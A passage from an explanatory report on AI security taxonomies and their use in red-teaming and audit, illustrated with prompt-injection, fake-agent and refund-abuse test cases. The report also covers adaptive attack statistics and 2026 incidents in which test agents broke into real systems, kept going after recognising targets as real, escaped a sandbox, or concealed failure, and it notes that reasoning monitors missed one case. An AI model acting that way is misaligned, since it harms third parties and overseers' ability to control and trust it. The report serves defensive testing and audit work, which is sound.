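- **Definition and Instructions** means that the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The agent may obey them without ever calling the tool, and they can change how it uses a different, trusted tool.
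- **Implementation** means that the tool's code does something extra. For example, an email tool might send the requested message and secretly copy it to the attacker.
- **Runtime Response** means that the tool returns false or manipulative content after the agent calls it.

MITRE rates the second form as realized, the first as demonstrated and the third as only feasible.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, made a different criticism that was already out of date. Its March 2026 note, a draft prepared with AI assistance, says ATLAS excludes lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised system to others. MITRE had created a Lateral Movement tactic in October 2025, but the note uses counts from the September 2025 release, which had 15 tactics and did not include it. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* describes AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more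 permissions than ordinary user accounts.

A narrower version of the criticism is correct. MITRE has added techniques AML.T0084 to AML.T0115 since September 2025, and none of them is specifically about one agent deceiving another. Those that mention lateral movement concern stolen credentials such as passwords and access tokens, which intruders used long before agents existed. An older technique, LLM Prompt Self-Replication, covers prompts that spread to other models by copying themselves into a model's output, but an attacker can mislead a second agent without a self-copying prompt.

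An analyst could classify the fake courier agent that reports forty parcels lost under OWASP's entry for insecure communication between agents or Cisco's subtechnique Trusted Agent Spoofing. In ATLAS, the analyst could treat the courier's agent as a malicious tool and choose Runtime Response, which includes deceptive data. This would record the false report but not that the shop's agent accepted it because nobody had verified the courier's identity.

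Cascading failures are harder to fit into ATLAS. With the forged recall notice, the attacker carries out only the first step, and the shop's agents spread the damage by carrying out their normal tasks. MITRE could record the refunds as the attack's impact, but a technique describes what an attacker does, and the agents' later actions are not the attacker's. Adding techniques would help ATLAS cover the fake courier, but to cover cascades, MITRE would have to record how the victim's own system spreads the damage.

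### The Anthropic test incidents

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests, although nobody had planted instructions or tampered with the models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to Anthropic, the prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

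| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
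| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet investigated in the same depth |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models broke into companies' systems using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. To these companies, Claude was the attacker, so they can describe what happened with older catalogues such as CWE and ATT&CK, which already cover such flaws and methods. The incidents are harder for Anthropic to classify, because it ran the agents and nobody had attacked them.

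| Framework | Closest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy | Misaligned outputs | Poor, because the class describes something an attacker causes |
| OWASP LLM list | Excessive Agency | Good for the internet connection, which the exercise didn't need |
| OWASP agentic list | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), Rogue Agents (ASI10) | Good for ASI02, doubtful for ASI10 |
| ATLAS | Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) | Poor, because it requires an adversary who launches the agent |
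| Cisco framework | Malware and Exploits | Covers the code in the package but not the break-ins |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Information security, value chain and component integration | Loose, though the second could cover the outside partner that built the tests |

Cisco's result is poor because its 25 safety categories classify content that a model produces, while its categories for actions describe what attackers do. A model that breaks into a database fits neither group. This is surprising because Cisco built the framework to cover both security and safety, and its definition of AI safety includes reliable and ethical behaviour, which the models in these incidents did not show.

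ASI10, Rogue Agents, seems a poor fit despite its name. OWASP illustrated it with the Replit agent, which concealed its failure, whereas Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The models did go to alarming lengths to complete the exercise they had been given. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish the package, and signing up for one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number.

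Whether ASI10 applies depends on what counts as departing from the job. If the job is only the task in the prompt, the models stuck to it too closely. If it also includes limits that any sensible employee would assume, such as not attacking strangers, they departed from it badly. ASI02 does not depend on how the job is defined, because it covers agents that do damage with tools they are allowed to use.

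ASI10 fits another 2026 incident better. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models, by contrast, found an open connection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Excessive Agency is a weaker match for this incident because the testers chose to provide the access.

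### Classifying a failure by what the model believed

Analysts applying an entry such as ASI10 may ask what the agent was trying to do, and their answer can change. In July Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models said they believed the real systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm.

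The change came partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they were given. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, although the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

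Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents. These results suggest that stating the permitted targets might also have been enough for Opus 4.7, but that it would be unwise to rely on that for Mythos 5. A framework that grouped the incidents under one heading would hide this difference.

The model's explanation can also mislead people classifying the incident. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. It is therefore safer to classify an incident by what the agent did and what its owner had authorised, and to record the model's stated beliefs separately as evidence that may prove wrong.

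## Using a framework in red-teaming

A red team picks an entry from the framework and tries to cause the failure it describes, preferably on a copy of the system, whereas an analyst classifying an incident starts with a failure and looks for the entry that fits it. The testers still have to decide what would count as that failure in this particular system, how many times to try, and what to conclude if the failure never occurs.

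### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out a procedure in eight phases. It came out on 20 October, 21 months after OWASP (2025) announced an earlier red-teaming guide, and covers models, applications, agents and systems that take in images or sound. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase of the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July. The draft ties its method to both OWASP lists, ATLAS and NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. At the online shop, the phases might go like this:

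1. **Planning.** The team sets objectives, chooses people with the right skills and agrees on rules of engagement, which state what it may attack. A framework supplies the candidate risks, and the team gives a reason for each one it leaves out.
2. **Reconnaissance.** The testers find out what they can about the assistant, such as which family of models it uses. They can sometimes infer this from how it refuses unsafe requests. ATLAS techniques such as Discover AI Agent Configuration suggest what else to look for.
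3. **Attack surface mapping.** The testers chart every point where somebody can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows and safeguards. They then lay a taxonomy over the chart to get a test plan. Product reviews get tests for indirect prompt injection, for example, and the refund tool gets tests for excessive agency.
4. **Exploitation.** The testers carry out the attacks, which the manual groups by the kind of harm they aim at. OWASP entries supply the failures to aim for, and ATLAS techniques supply ways of causing them.
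5. **Persistence.** The testers check whether a compromise outlasts the conversation and whether they can push the agent into actions it should not take. OWASP's entry on memory poisoning (ASI06) is a reason to look again in a new session.
6. **Impact assessment.** The testers work out what data got out, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is. Frameworks help least here, because the answer depends on the shop's own records and refund limits.
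7. **Reporting.** The testers give success rates and other measurements that somebody else can reproduce, and file each finding under its identifiers.
8. **Remediation.** The shop fixes the flaws, and each confirmed attack gets a matching detection rule. The attack also becomes a regression test, which runs automatically when developers change the software. ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations suggest possible fixes.

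A framework helps most when a team is mapping the attack surface, because anything missing from the test plan will probably go untested. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* also puts identifying threats before designing attacks. A team that starts with jailbreak prompts collected from the internet will test only what those prompts cover.

Red teams usually spend too little time on planning. The prompts in Anthropic's test incidents did not specify which systems the models could attack, so the rules of engagement should list permitted targets. Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, reports in its guide *OWASP Red Teaming* that OWASP recommends including AI engineers, security experts and specialists in ethics or compliance. Promptfoo would invite more people, and mentions that Air Canada's lawyers and marketers probably wanted to be involved once the airline was liable for its chatbot's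 advice. The shop should include somebody who handles refunds, because they know which refunds are wrong.

### From an entry to a set of tests

OWASP entries such as Excessive Agency are too general to test directly. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, recommend turning each entry into a set of starting prompts, ways to vary them, criteria for a violation and a link to the fix. They work at Infosys, an IT services company, and drew on 4,340 records of research from 2022 to 2025. The recommendation is their own synthesis, and they did not measure whether teams that follow it find more flaws.

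Suppose the shop's customer-service agent can look up orders and issue refunds. Customers may get refunds only on their own orders, for no more than they paid, and a member of staff must approve any refund above £50. One test for excessive agency could look like this:

| Step | The testers' decision |
|---|---|
| Choose the entry | Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026), specifically excessive autonomy |
| State the forbidden result | The payment system issues a refund above £50 without staff approval |
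| Write starting inputs | Five situations in which a customer wants more than £50 |
| Vary them | Four versions of each situation, making 20 inputs |
| Fix the rule for judging success | The attack succeeds if the test ledger shows such a payment, whatever the agent tells the customer |
| Record the finding | LLM03:2026, with the successes and attempts, the date, and the versions of the model, system prompt and tools |

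The other two causes of excessive agency need their own forbidden results. For excessive permissions, the result could be a refund on another customer's order. For excessive functionality, it could be the agent using the refund tool to change a customer's bank details, which its job never requires. A developer would fix the three causes in different places, so reporting only that the agent "showed excessive agency" would not help much.

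Writing down the forbidden result often exposes a gap in the policy. For example, it may be unclear whether an agent that gives a customer two £40 refunds on one order has broken the £50 rule. The shop has to settle this before the first run, or the testers will decide it after seeing the result.

Testers could start with a polite request for £80 for a broken lamp, which contains no attack, because OWASP's entry also covers damage from ambiguous or unexpected output. In other tests, a customer could claim that a manager has already agreed to the payment, or the demand could appear in a delivery note that the agent reads. The testers should also include vague requests, such as asking the agent to deal with whatever a message says, because *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that injections succeeded much more often when the user had left the choice of action to the content the agent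 was reading.

For the variations, Srivastava and colleagues suggest paraphrasing, translation and obfuscation. They report that developers tune safeguards mainly on English, so translation is worth the effort even for a mostly English-speaking team. Automated variation can produce very large sets of prompts. JailBench, a Chinese-language test set, contains 10,800, expanded from 540 harmful prompts.

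The testers also need legitimate requests, such as a £30 refund for a parcel that tracking records show as lost, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests but be useless to the shop.

The finding can also include identifiers from other frameworks. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to safeguards in 25 frameworks, so the testers don't have to look up each match. Auditors may need those matches later, but the developer mainly needs the forbidden result and the input that caused it.

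### Judging whether an attack worked

The rule in the table refers to the ledger because a model can announce a refund that it never issued, or issue one without mentioning it. The testers should also count the forbidden refunds that the agent requested but the payment software blocked. If the agent makes 24 such requests in 300 runs and the software blocks them all, the forbidden result has a rate of zero, but the 24 requests show how much the shop depends on that software.

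The testers can check the payment software without the model by sending it a request for £80 with no approval and seeing whether it pays. Ordinary code produces the same result for the same request, so a few direct tests of each rule are more informative than hundreds of chats with the model.

This only works if the test system has the real permission checks. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for scripting attacks, does not supply them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* warns that references to memory, roles or permissions in PyRIT tests are simulated and not enforced. A tester could tell the model in a prompt that it has a £50 limit and watch it comply, but that would not show whether the shop's software enforces the limit.

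Some results, such as bad advice or an insult, exist only as text, and someone has to read them. Automated red-teaming usually involves three models: one writes the attacks, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer breaks the rules. Judges make mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which modest changes to an answer's style raised a judge's rate of missed violations by up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases, deliberate manipulation made a judge classify every harmful answer as safe. A safeguard can therefore seem to work only because it changes how the answers look to the judge. Srivastava and colleagues recommend using several judges and having people check a sample.

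### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose the testers run the 20 inputs 15 times each, and none of the 300 runs produces a forbidden refund. The true success rate may still be above zero. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
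|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Unless the sample is small, 3 divided by n is close enough to the exact bound. If the true success rate were above the bound, the chance of all n attempts failing would be less than 5%. This does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe.

An attack with a 1% success rate is likely to work eventually if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. NeuralTrust lists this kind of measure, called pass@k for k attempts, among the manual's metrics. Whether 87% is acceptable depends on the harm. The shop might tolerate an occasional wrongful refund of £80, particularly if it limits how many messages one customer can send, but not an attack that exposes the whole customer database.

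If some attacks succeed, the report should still include the upper bound on the success rate. Three successes in 300 attempts give an observed rate of 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%.

The shop's 300 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they contain only 20 different inputs. If each input either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing and the bound is 14%, not 1%. The right bound is between the two, since models vary from run to run but some inputs consistently work better than others. The testers would usually learn more by using the 300 runs to test 100 inputs three times each.

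Judging errors loosen the bound further. If the judge detects only three out of four successes and misses the rest at random, 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 1.3%. If it consistently misses one kind of success, adjusting the bound this way won't help.

Attack success rates are hard to compare across applications. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, which testers should probe with questions about banking. A low success rate on irrelevant prompts is weak evidence that the chatbot is secure.

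### Attackers who learn from failure

Real attackers read each refusal and change their approach, so their attempts aren't independent and the chance of success can rise as they go. Suppose it is 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and 5% for each of the next 50, because the attacker has worked out what triggers the agent's refusals. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then about 95%, compared with 63% if the rate had stayed at 1%. Once an attack works, the attacker can also reuse it or give it to other people.

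Recent studies mostly find that fixed test sets overstate how well defences work. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. Their adaptive attack program received only whether each injection had succeeded, and used that to write the next one. One defence, a filter called PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. In tests using a small open model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

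In tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Adaptive attacks got past all of these except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. This result is consistent with OWASP's advice to put limits in the software around the model.

How much an adaptive attack improves on a fixed one also depends on the model. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports attacks on agents in scenarios that pair an ordinary task with a harmful goal. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, a single fixed attack succeeded in 10% of scenarios. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 24% with up to 133 attempts per scenario, and in 43% with up to 529. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and the adaptive attacker with up to 529 attempts succeeded in 6. The gap can therefore be small for a well-defended model, but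 a tester can't know that without running the adaptive test.

A failed adaptive search doesn't prove that a system is safe. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method that makes agents more resistant to injection, reports an adaptive attack on its own model. The attacking program received no signal showing which candidates were better, so it could not improve them. The paper does not count this as a success, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It limits its claims to fixed attacks, which more developers should do.

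A fixed set of tests takes little effort to repeat, so the shop can run it after every software update to check whether an old flaw has returned. To estimate how well the agent resists a determined attacker, the shop needs adaptive tests, and the report should state how many attempts the attacker had.

### STRIDE-AI and its case study

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) combines several frameworks into one assessment method. It adapts STRIDE, an older checklist of threats to ordinary software. For instance, tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes getting around the model's safety rules. The assessment has six phases: defining the scope, finding the assets, modelling threats, assessing vulnerabilities, attempting attacks and reporting. A web tool suggests relevant OWASP and ATLAS entries and keeps each phase locked until the assessor finishes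 the previous one.

The method scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and anything lower is low.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read emails from its customers. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five categories and ran each three times. Two reviewers judged the answers. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time, and the risk score for injection was 20. After the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails to separate them from instructions, the success rate fell to 15% and the score to 10.

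The drop is too large to be due to chance, but at a 15% success rate, ten independent attempts would still give an attacker about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. "Medium" therefore looks too low for a risk with the maximum impact score. The case study also doesn't describe any adaptive attack on the repaired chatbot, even though Willison got around a similar use of markers in 2023 without tampering with them.

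At least some of the percentages must be rounded, because ten prompts run three times each make 30 attempts per category, and 85% of 30 is 25.5.

The most dramatic result is hard to interpret. After reading a malicious email, the chatbot said it had made a user an administrator, then printed what looked like a list of accounts and passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report that the user's privileges really changed and that the user database leaked. But they describe a chatbot that answers questions from documents, and they mention no tool that could change anyone's privileges. The chatbot may have invented both the change and the list. The attack still succeeded by their criteria, because the chatbot had gone outside its job, but a developer would need to know whether any real passwords had leaked.

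The STRIDE-AI paper acknowledges that one test of a small model, Llama-3-8b, can't show how the method would work elsewhere, and that different assessors might give different scores. The case is a useful example of how to go from a framework entry to a fix and a retest. It provides little evidence that STRIDE-AI finds more flaws than another method would, because nobody tested the same chatbot without STRIDE-AI.

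### MITRE's emulation playbooks

Emulation means reproducing the known behaviour of attackers step by step. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's Secure AI project has produced guidance and playbooks for doing this against AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that automates computer setup, so a team can choose which model to test. In May 2026 they planned to release the code publicly and to connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for running simulated attacks.

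Two companies that run the same playbook can compare results more easily than if each writes its own tests for the same ATLAS technique. A company can also rerun the playbook after it changes models. Cunningham and Dotter don't give success rates or say what the playbooks have uncovered, so it is too early to judge how useful they are. Like any fixed test, a script that repeats known steps can miss attacks that need different ones, unless the team adapts it when a step fails.

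ATLAS's maturity levels can help a team decide which techniques to emulate first. Srivastava and colleagues suggest linking several techniques into one scenario and adding steps from ATT&CK for the conventional parts of the attack. At the shop, testers could plant a passage in the searchable documents, see whether it leads the agent to misuse its refund tool, and then check whether a stolen password would let them do the same without the agent.

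### Framework labels in test tools

Open-source tools can generate and run many of these tests. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) recommends NVIDIA's garak for scanning a model for jailbreaks, injection and leaks, PyRIT for scripting attacks that take several messages, and Promptfoo for testing applications and agents. Aracan's *Red team your AI model with garak* (2026) introduces garak to developers with the example of a company's internal chatbot. The Agent Security Index comparison relies on the projects' own documentation and doesn't test which tool finds the most flaws. It also notes that Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, which sells some of the models that people test with Promptfoo.

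Promptfoo organises its tests into plugins, each of which generates inputs for one kind of failure. The online guide *Red Team Frameworks and Plugins* matches plugins to OWASP entries and describes the evidence each test produces. For the "excessive-agency" plugin, the evidence is actions taken without the user's consent or outside the permitted scope. A team can therefore start from an OWASP entry, run the matching plugin and file the results under the same entry.

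The guide also illustrates several problems with labels. It numbers Excessive Agency LLM08, as in OWASP's 2023 list, but in the 2026 edition that number belongs to Hidden Context Exposure. It lists "Model Bias" as LLM10, although no edition of OWASP's list has had an entry by that name. It also lists the excessive-agency plugin beside at least three entries, so one failed test could count as several findings.

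Even a correct label only describes what the test was designed to find. A general plugin may try to get an agent to exceed its role, but it can't target the shop's £50 limit unless somebody adds it. A green tick beside Excessive Agency in a report could mean that the agent resisted a few generic prompts and that nobody tested the refund tool. To interpret the tick, a reader needs the plugin's name and version, the number of attempts and the rule for judging success.

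### What testers miss with and without a list

Testers who work from a list may find only what is on it. For example, ATLAS has no technique specifically for one agent deceiving another, so a team working through it might never try a fake courier agent that reports forty parcels lost. Lists can also make testers stop too early, because completing every row feels like finishing the job.

Testers without a list don't necessarily look more widely, though. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, which found that most red-teaming of generative AI focuses narrowly on jailbreak prompts and similar attacks. Automated attackers show the same tendency when their designers reward them only for succeeding. Damianakis and Psounis compared two strategies, each limited to 529 attempts per scenario. The first reworked one strong attack and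 succeeded in 67% of scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques in a taxonomy of prompt injection. The second worked through the taxonomy and succeeded in 43% of scenarios, but with 31 techniques.

The extra coverage is useful because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique. Coverage also affects repairs. In another study they cite, a model became slightly more vulnerable to a different kind of attack after developers trained it on attacks that followed two patterns.

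Their own results also illustrate the objection. They used the same taxonomy to generate attacks and to count them, which favours their program. When they instead measured variety by comparing the meaning of the successful injections, a rival program did as well or better across all the scenarios. Three techniques in the taxonomy worked for rival programs but never for theirs.

Using the same list makes results only partly comparable. If the shop and a competitor both report no successful attacks under LLM03, the shared identifier means only that both tested for the same kind of risk. Their results are comparable only if they also used similar inputs, numbers of attempts and rules for judging success.

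The objection justifies leaving time for testing without a list, but not abandoning lists. In a week, the shop's testers could spend four days on the plan and one day trying any attacks they think of from the system's design, ideally with somebody who did not write the plan. If a failure fits no entry, they should record it without an identifier instead of forcing it into the nearest category. They should also add it to the regression tests and consider submitting it to ATLAS.

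## Using a framework in audit

An auditor can't pass or fail a company against an attack list, because the list doesn't set requirements or criteria for evidence. OWASP's entry on Excessive Agency, for example, explains what can go wrong when the online shop's agent issues refunds, and recommends that a person confirm high-impact actions. It doesn't specify the amount above which a refund needs confirmation, how many past refunds an auditor should sample, or what record would prove that somebody approved a refund. The shop has to get these requirements and criteria from somewhere else.

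OWASP calls its older list for web applications "primarily an awareness document" and "the bare minimum" for testing in its advice on using the list as a standard. Some of the listed risks are hard to test. A scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs, but an auditor has to interview staff and look at a sample of past incident responses to find out whether logging is effective. OWASP also discourages claiming full coverage of the list because such claims are "simply untrue".

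NVISO, a security testing company, reports in *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) that the web categories have become broader over the years, and half of them now cover more than 30 CWE weaknesses each. NVISO advises against ordering a penetration test "according to the Top 10". A supplier's claim to comply with the LLM list or the agentic list also deserves suspicion, since the entries in those lists are at least as broad.

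### Standards and laws that set requirements

| Document | Publisher | What an auditor can take from it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Outcomes that a company should achieve when it manages AI risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Requirements for an AI management system | No, but companies can be certified |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | No |
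| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Control objectives | No |
| AI Act | European Union | Legal duties that depend on the type of system | Yes |
| AI Security Verification Standard | OWASP | Technical requirements that a tester can check | No |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. At the shop, these would mean making somebody responsible for the refund agent, working out whom it could harm, testing it, and deciding which problems to fix first. The Generative AI Profile adds suggested actions for the twelve risks it lists. An auditor can check that the shop did all this, but the shop chooses its own tests and pass mark.

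ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. An auditor checks that the company has a process for assessing AI risks, follows it and corrects its failures. The certificate applies to the process, so a certified company can still have an agent that pays out £80 when it shouldn't. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard has no taxonomy of technical failures and no method for scoring them. ISO/IEC 27090 covers subject matter much closer to that of the attack lists, but it is guidance, so a company can't be certified against it.

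The AI Controls Matrix is more detailed. Its first version, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. A company can use them as a checklist for itself and its suppliers.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect on different dates. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, and lists data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion among the attacks to guard against. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. The shop's assistant probably falls under neither article, though its model provider may fall under Article 55.

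These duties are general, so European standards bodies are writing a more detailed security standard. Under the Act, once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers.

Volunteers have influenced these formal standards. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free 384-page guide to AI security, says it shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft standard for the AI Act. OWASP lists 83 contributors from 25 countries and credits one of them with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026. This is the project's own account and doesn't show how much of its text the standards bodies kept. But an auditor who finds the same threat in the Exchange and in ISO/IEC 27090 shouldn't treat them as two independent sources.

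### OWASP's verification standard

Auditors can also directly use OWASP's *AI Security Verification Standard* (AISVS), which has reached version 1.0. Its *Preface* says that each requirement must be objectively verifiable by testing, inspection or audit. The standard excludes aspirational guidance and controls that serve only business goals.

Each AISVS requirement has a level from 1 to 3, according to how much assurance the system needs. The shop would presumably choose a higher level for its refund agent than for a chatbot that only gives opening hours. OWASP describes its Top 10 lists as a way to raise awareness of risks and AISVS as the source of detailed controls for them. It also says AISVS supplies testable technical controls for NIST's framework and complements ISO/IEC 42001 with implementation checks.

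In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard calls the standard a practical way to verify that companies build and run AI systems securely. Beard works for LRQA, an assurance company that stands to gain from more verification, but the point is fair. A requirement that two auditors would judge the same way is more useful to a buyer than a promise to consider the OWASP Top 10.

OWASP locks the folder containing each stable release and puts later changes in a new one. If a 2026 audit cites a requirement from version 1.0, an auditor in 2029 can read the same text.

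### OWASP's two crosswalks

A company that already follows several standards doesn't want to test for each one separately. Crosswalks help it find where the standards overlap. OWASP released two crosswalks within a month.

The larger one, the GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk of 1 September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. According to OWASP, organisations can use it to see which controls address a given risk and where they have gaps. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes the spring 2026 version, which covered 41 entries from three lists: the ten LLM risks, the ten agentic risks and 21 risks to data. Each file shows which controls in one framework address the entries of one list. A bank in the EU could open the file that maps the agentic list to DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, and see which articles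 might apply to an agent with a poisoned memory.

The other crosswalk is an appendix to the 2026 LLM list. Invicti names its nine targets:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile
- OWASP's agentic list, its list of data security risks and its AI Vulnerability Scoring System
- The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI Act is among them, so a company that needs those has to use the larger crosswalk.

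The 2025 edition put its links in the individual entries. The appendix replaces those links and states which version of each framework it used, so the references stay correct when a framework changes. But they also go out of date. Ten weeks after OWASP published the appendix, MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK, so an auditor who relies on the appendix will miss the closest match in ATT&CK.

### What a match means

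*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a guide for people who make crosswalks, criticizes many mappings for not explaining how the two matched items are related. It gives the example of a mapping that matches a standard's control on identity governance to NIST's control on account management. The two controls could be equivalent or just overlap, or one could be part of the other, a prerequisite for it or a help in achieving it. If the mapping doesn't specify which, readers have to read both documents, and the mapping saves them only the time it takes to find them.

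Scarfone and colleagues recommend that anyone writing a mapping write down its purpose, then choose a style of relationship before comparing the items pair by pair. One style comes from set theory. If A is everything one item requires and B is everything the other requires, A may equal B, contain it, sit inside it, overlap with it or have nothing in common with it. If the shop has met B in full, it has also met A if the two are equal or A sits inside B. If they only overlap, the shop still has work to do, and the mapping doesn't show how much.

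Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) applies this method to the web list over 52 pages. It records, for example, that Broken Access Control "intersects with" a control on continuous monitoring. This is an accurate and rather modest claim, because monitoring may reveal that someone is reading other people's orders but doesn't stop them.

Different people check the matches, depending on the project. In a NIST programme, subject experts submit mappings in a standard format, and NIST displays them together so that people can compare them. OWASP's crosswalk is open source, so anyone can propose a correction. Guilherme Junior also describes an automatic validator, which checks sections, links and counts. It would catch a missing file or a broken link, but a person has to judge whether a control addresses a risk.

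People increasingly ask language models to draft mappings, which adds another source of error. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that a model can invent a category plausible enough to pass a spot check. A simple program can catch this by looking up every category in the official list. The Alliance also suggests comparing the model's matches with those from an independent source, such as a published crosswalk through a third framework, and investigating any differences. Agreement is encouraging, but both sources could still wrongly match a control that only sounds relevant.

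Even a perfect mapping shows only that a control covers the right subject. Suppose the shop maps Excessive Agency to a control requiring human approval, and has a written policy that staff approve large refunds. The policy meets the control on paper, but if the agent's refund tool bypasses the approval screen, the safeguard does nothing, and no mapping will reveal the failure.

For this reason, people should be careful with the crosswalk's web tool, which offers to score a company's coverage "in 60 seconds". The user selects the frameworks the company has implemented, and the tool shows the gaps. It can also take test results, which would make the score more meaningful. Without test results, the score measures how well the selected frameworks cover OWASP's lists if the company has implemented them properly, and an audit is supposed to check whether it has.

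### One finding from test to remaining risk

The shop's rule that staff must approve refunds above £50 is a convenient example. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Test result | In 300 runs, the agent issued six refunds above £50 without approval |
| Framework entry | LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency, specifically excessive autonomy |
| Severity | 4.3 out of 10 (medium) under CVSS, but high on the shop's own scale, because any customer can keep trying |
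| Required safeguard | The payment software must reject a refund above £50 unless it has a staff approval for that order and amount |
| Evidence of the fix | The code change, the name of its reviewer, the date it went live and a log of the software rejecting a test request for £80 |
| Retest | The software passes direct checks, and another 300 runs produce no forbidden refund, although the agent requests seven |
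| Remaining risk | Wrongful refunds of up to £50 each, with a limit of 20 automatic refunds a day, which a named manager accepts until March |

The framework supplies only the second row. Its advice may also suggest the safeguard, but the exact requirement comes from the shop's policy. If the shop also follows ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Controls Matrix, a crosswalk can help it attach the same evidence to the relevant clauses.

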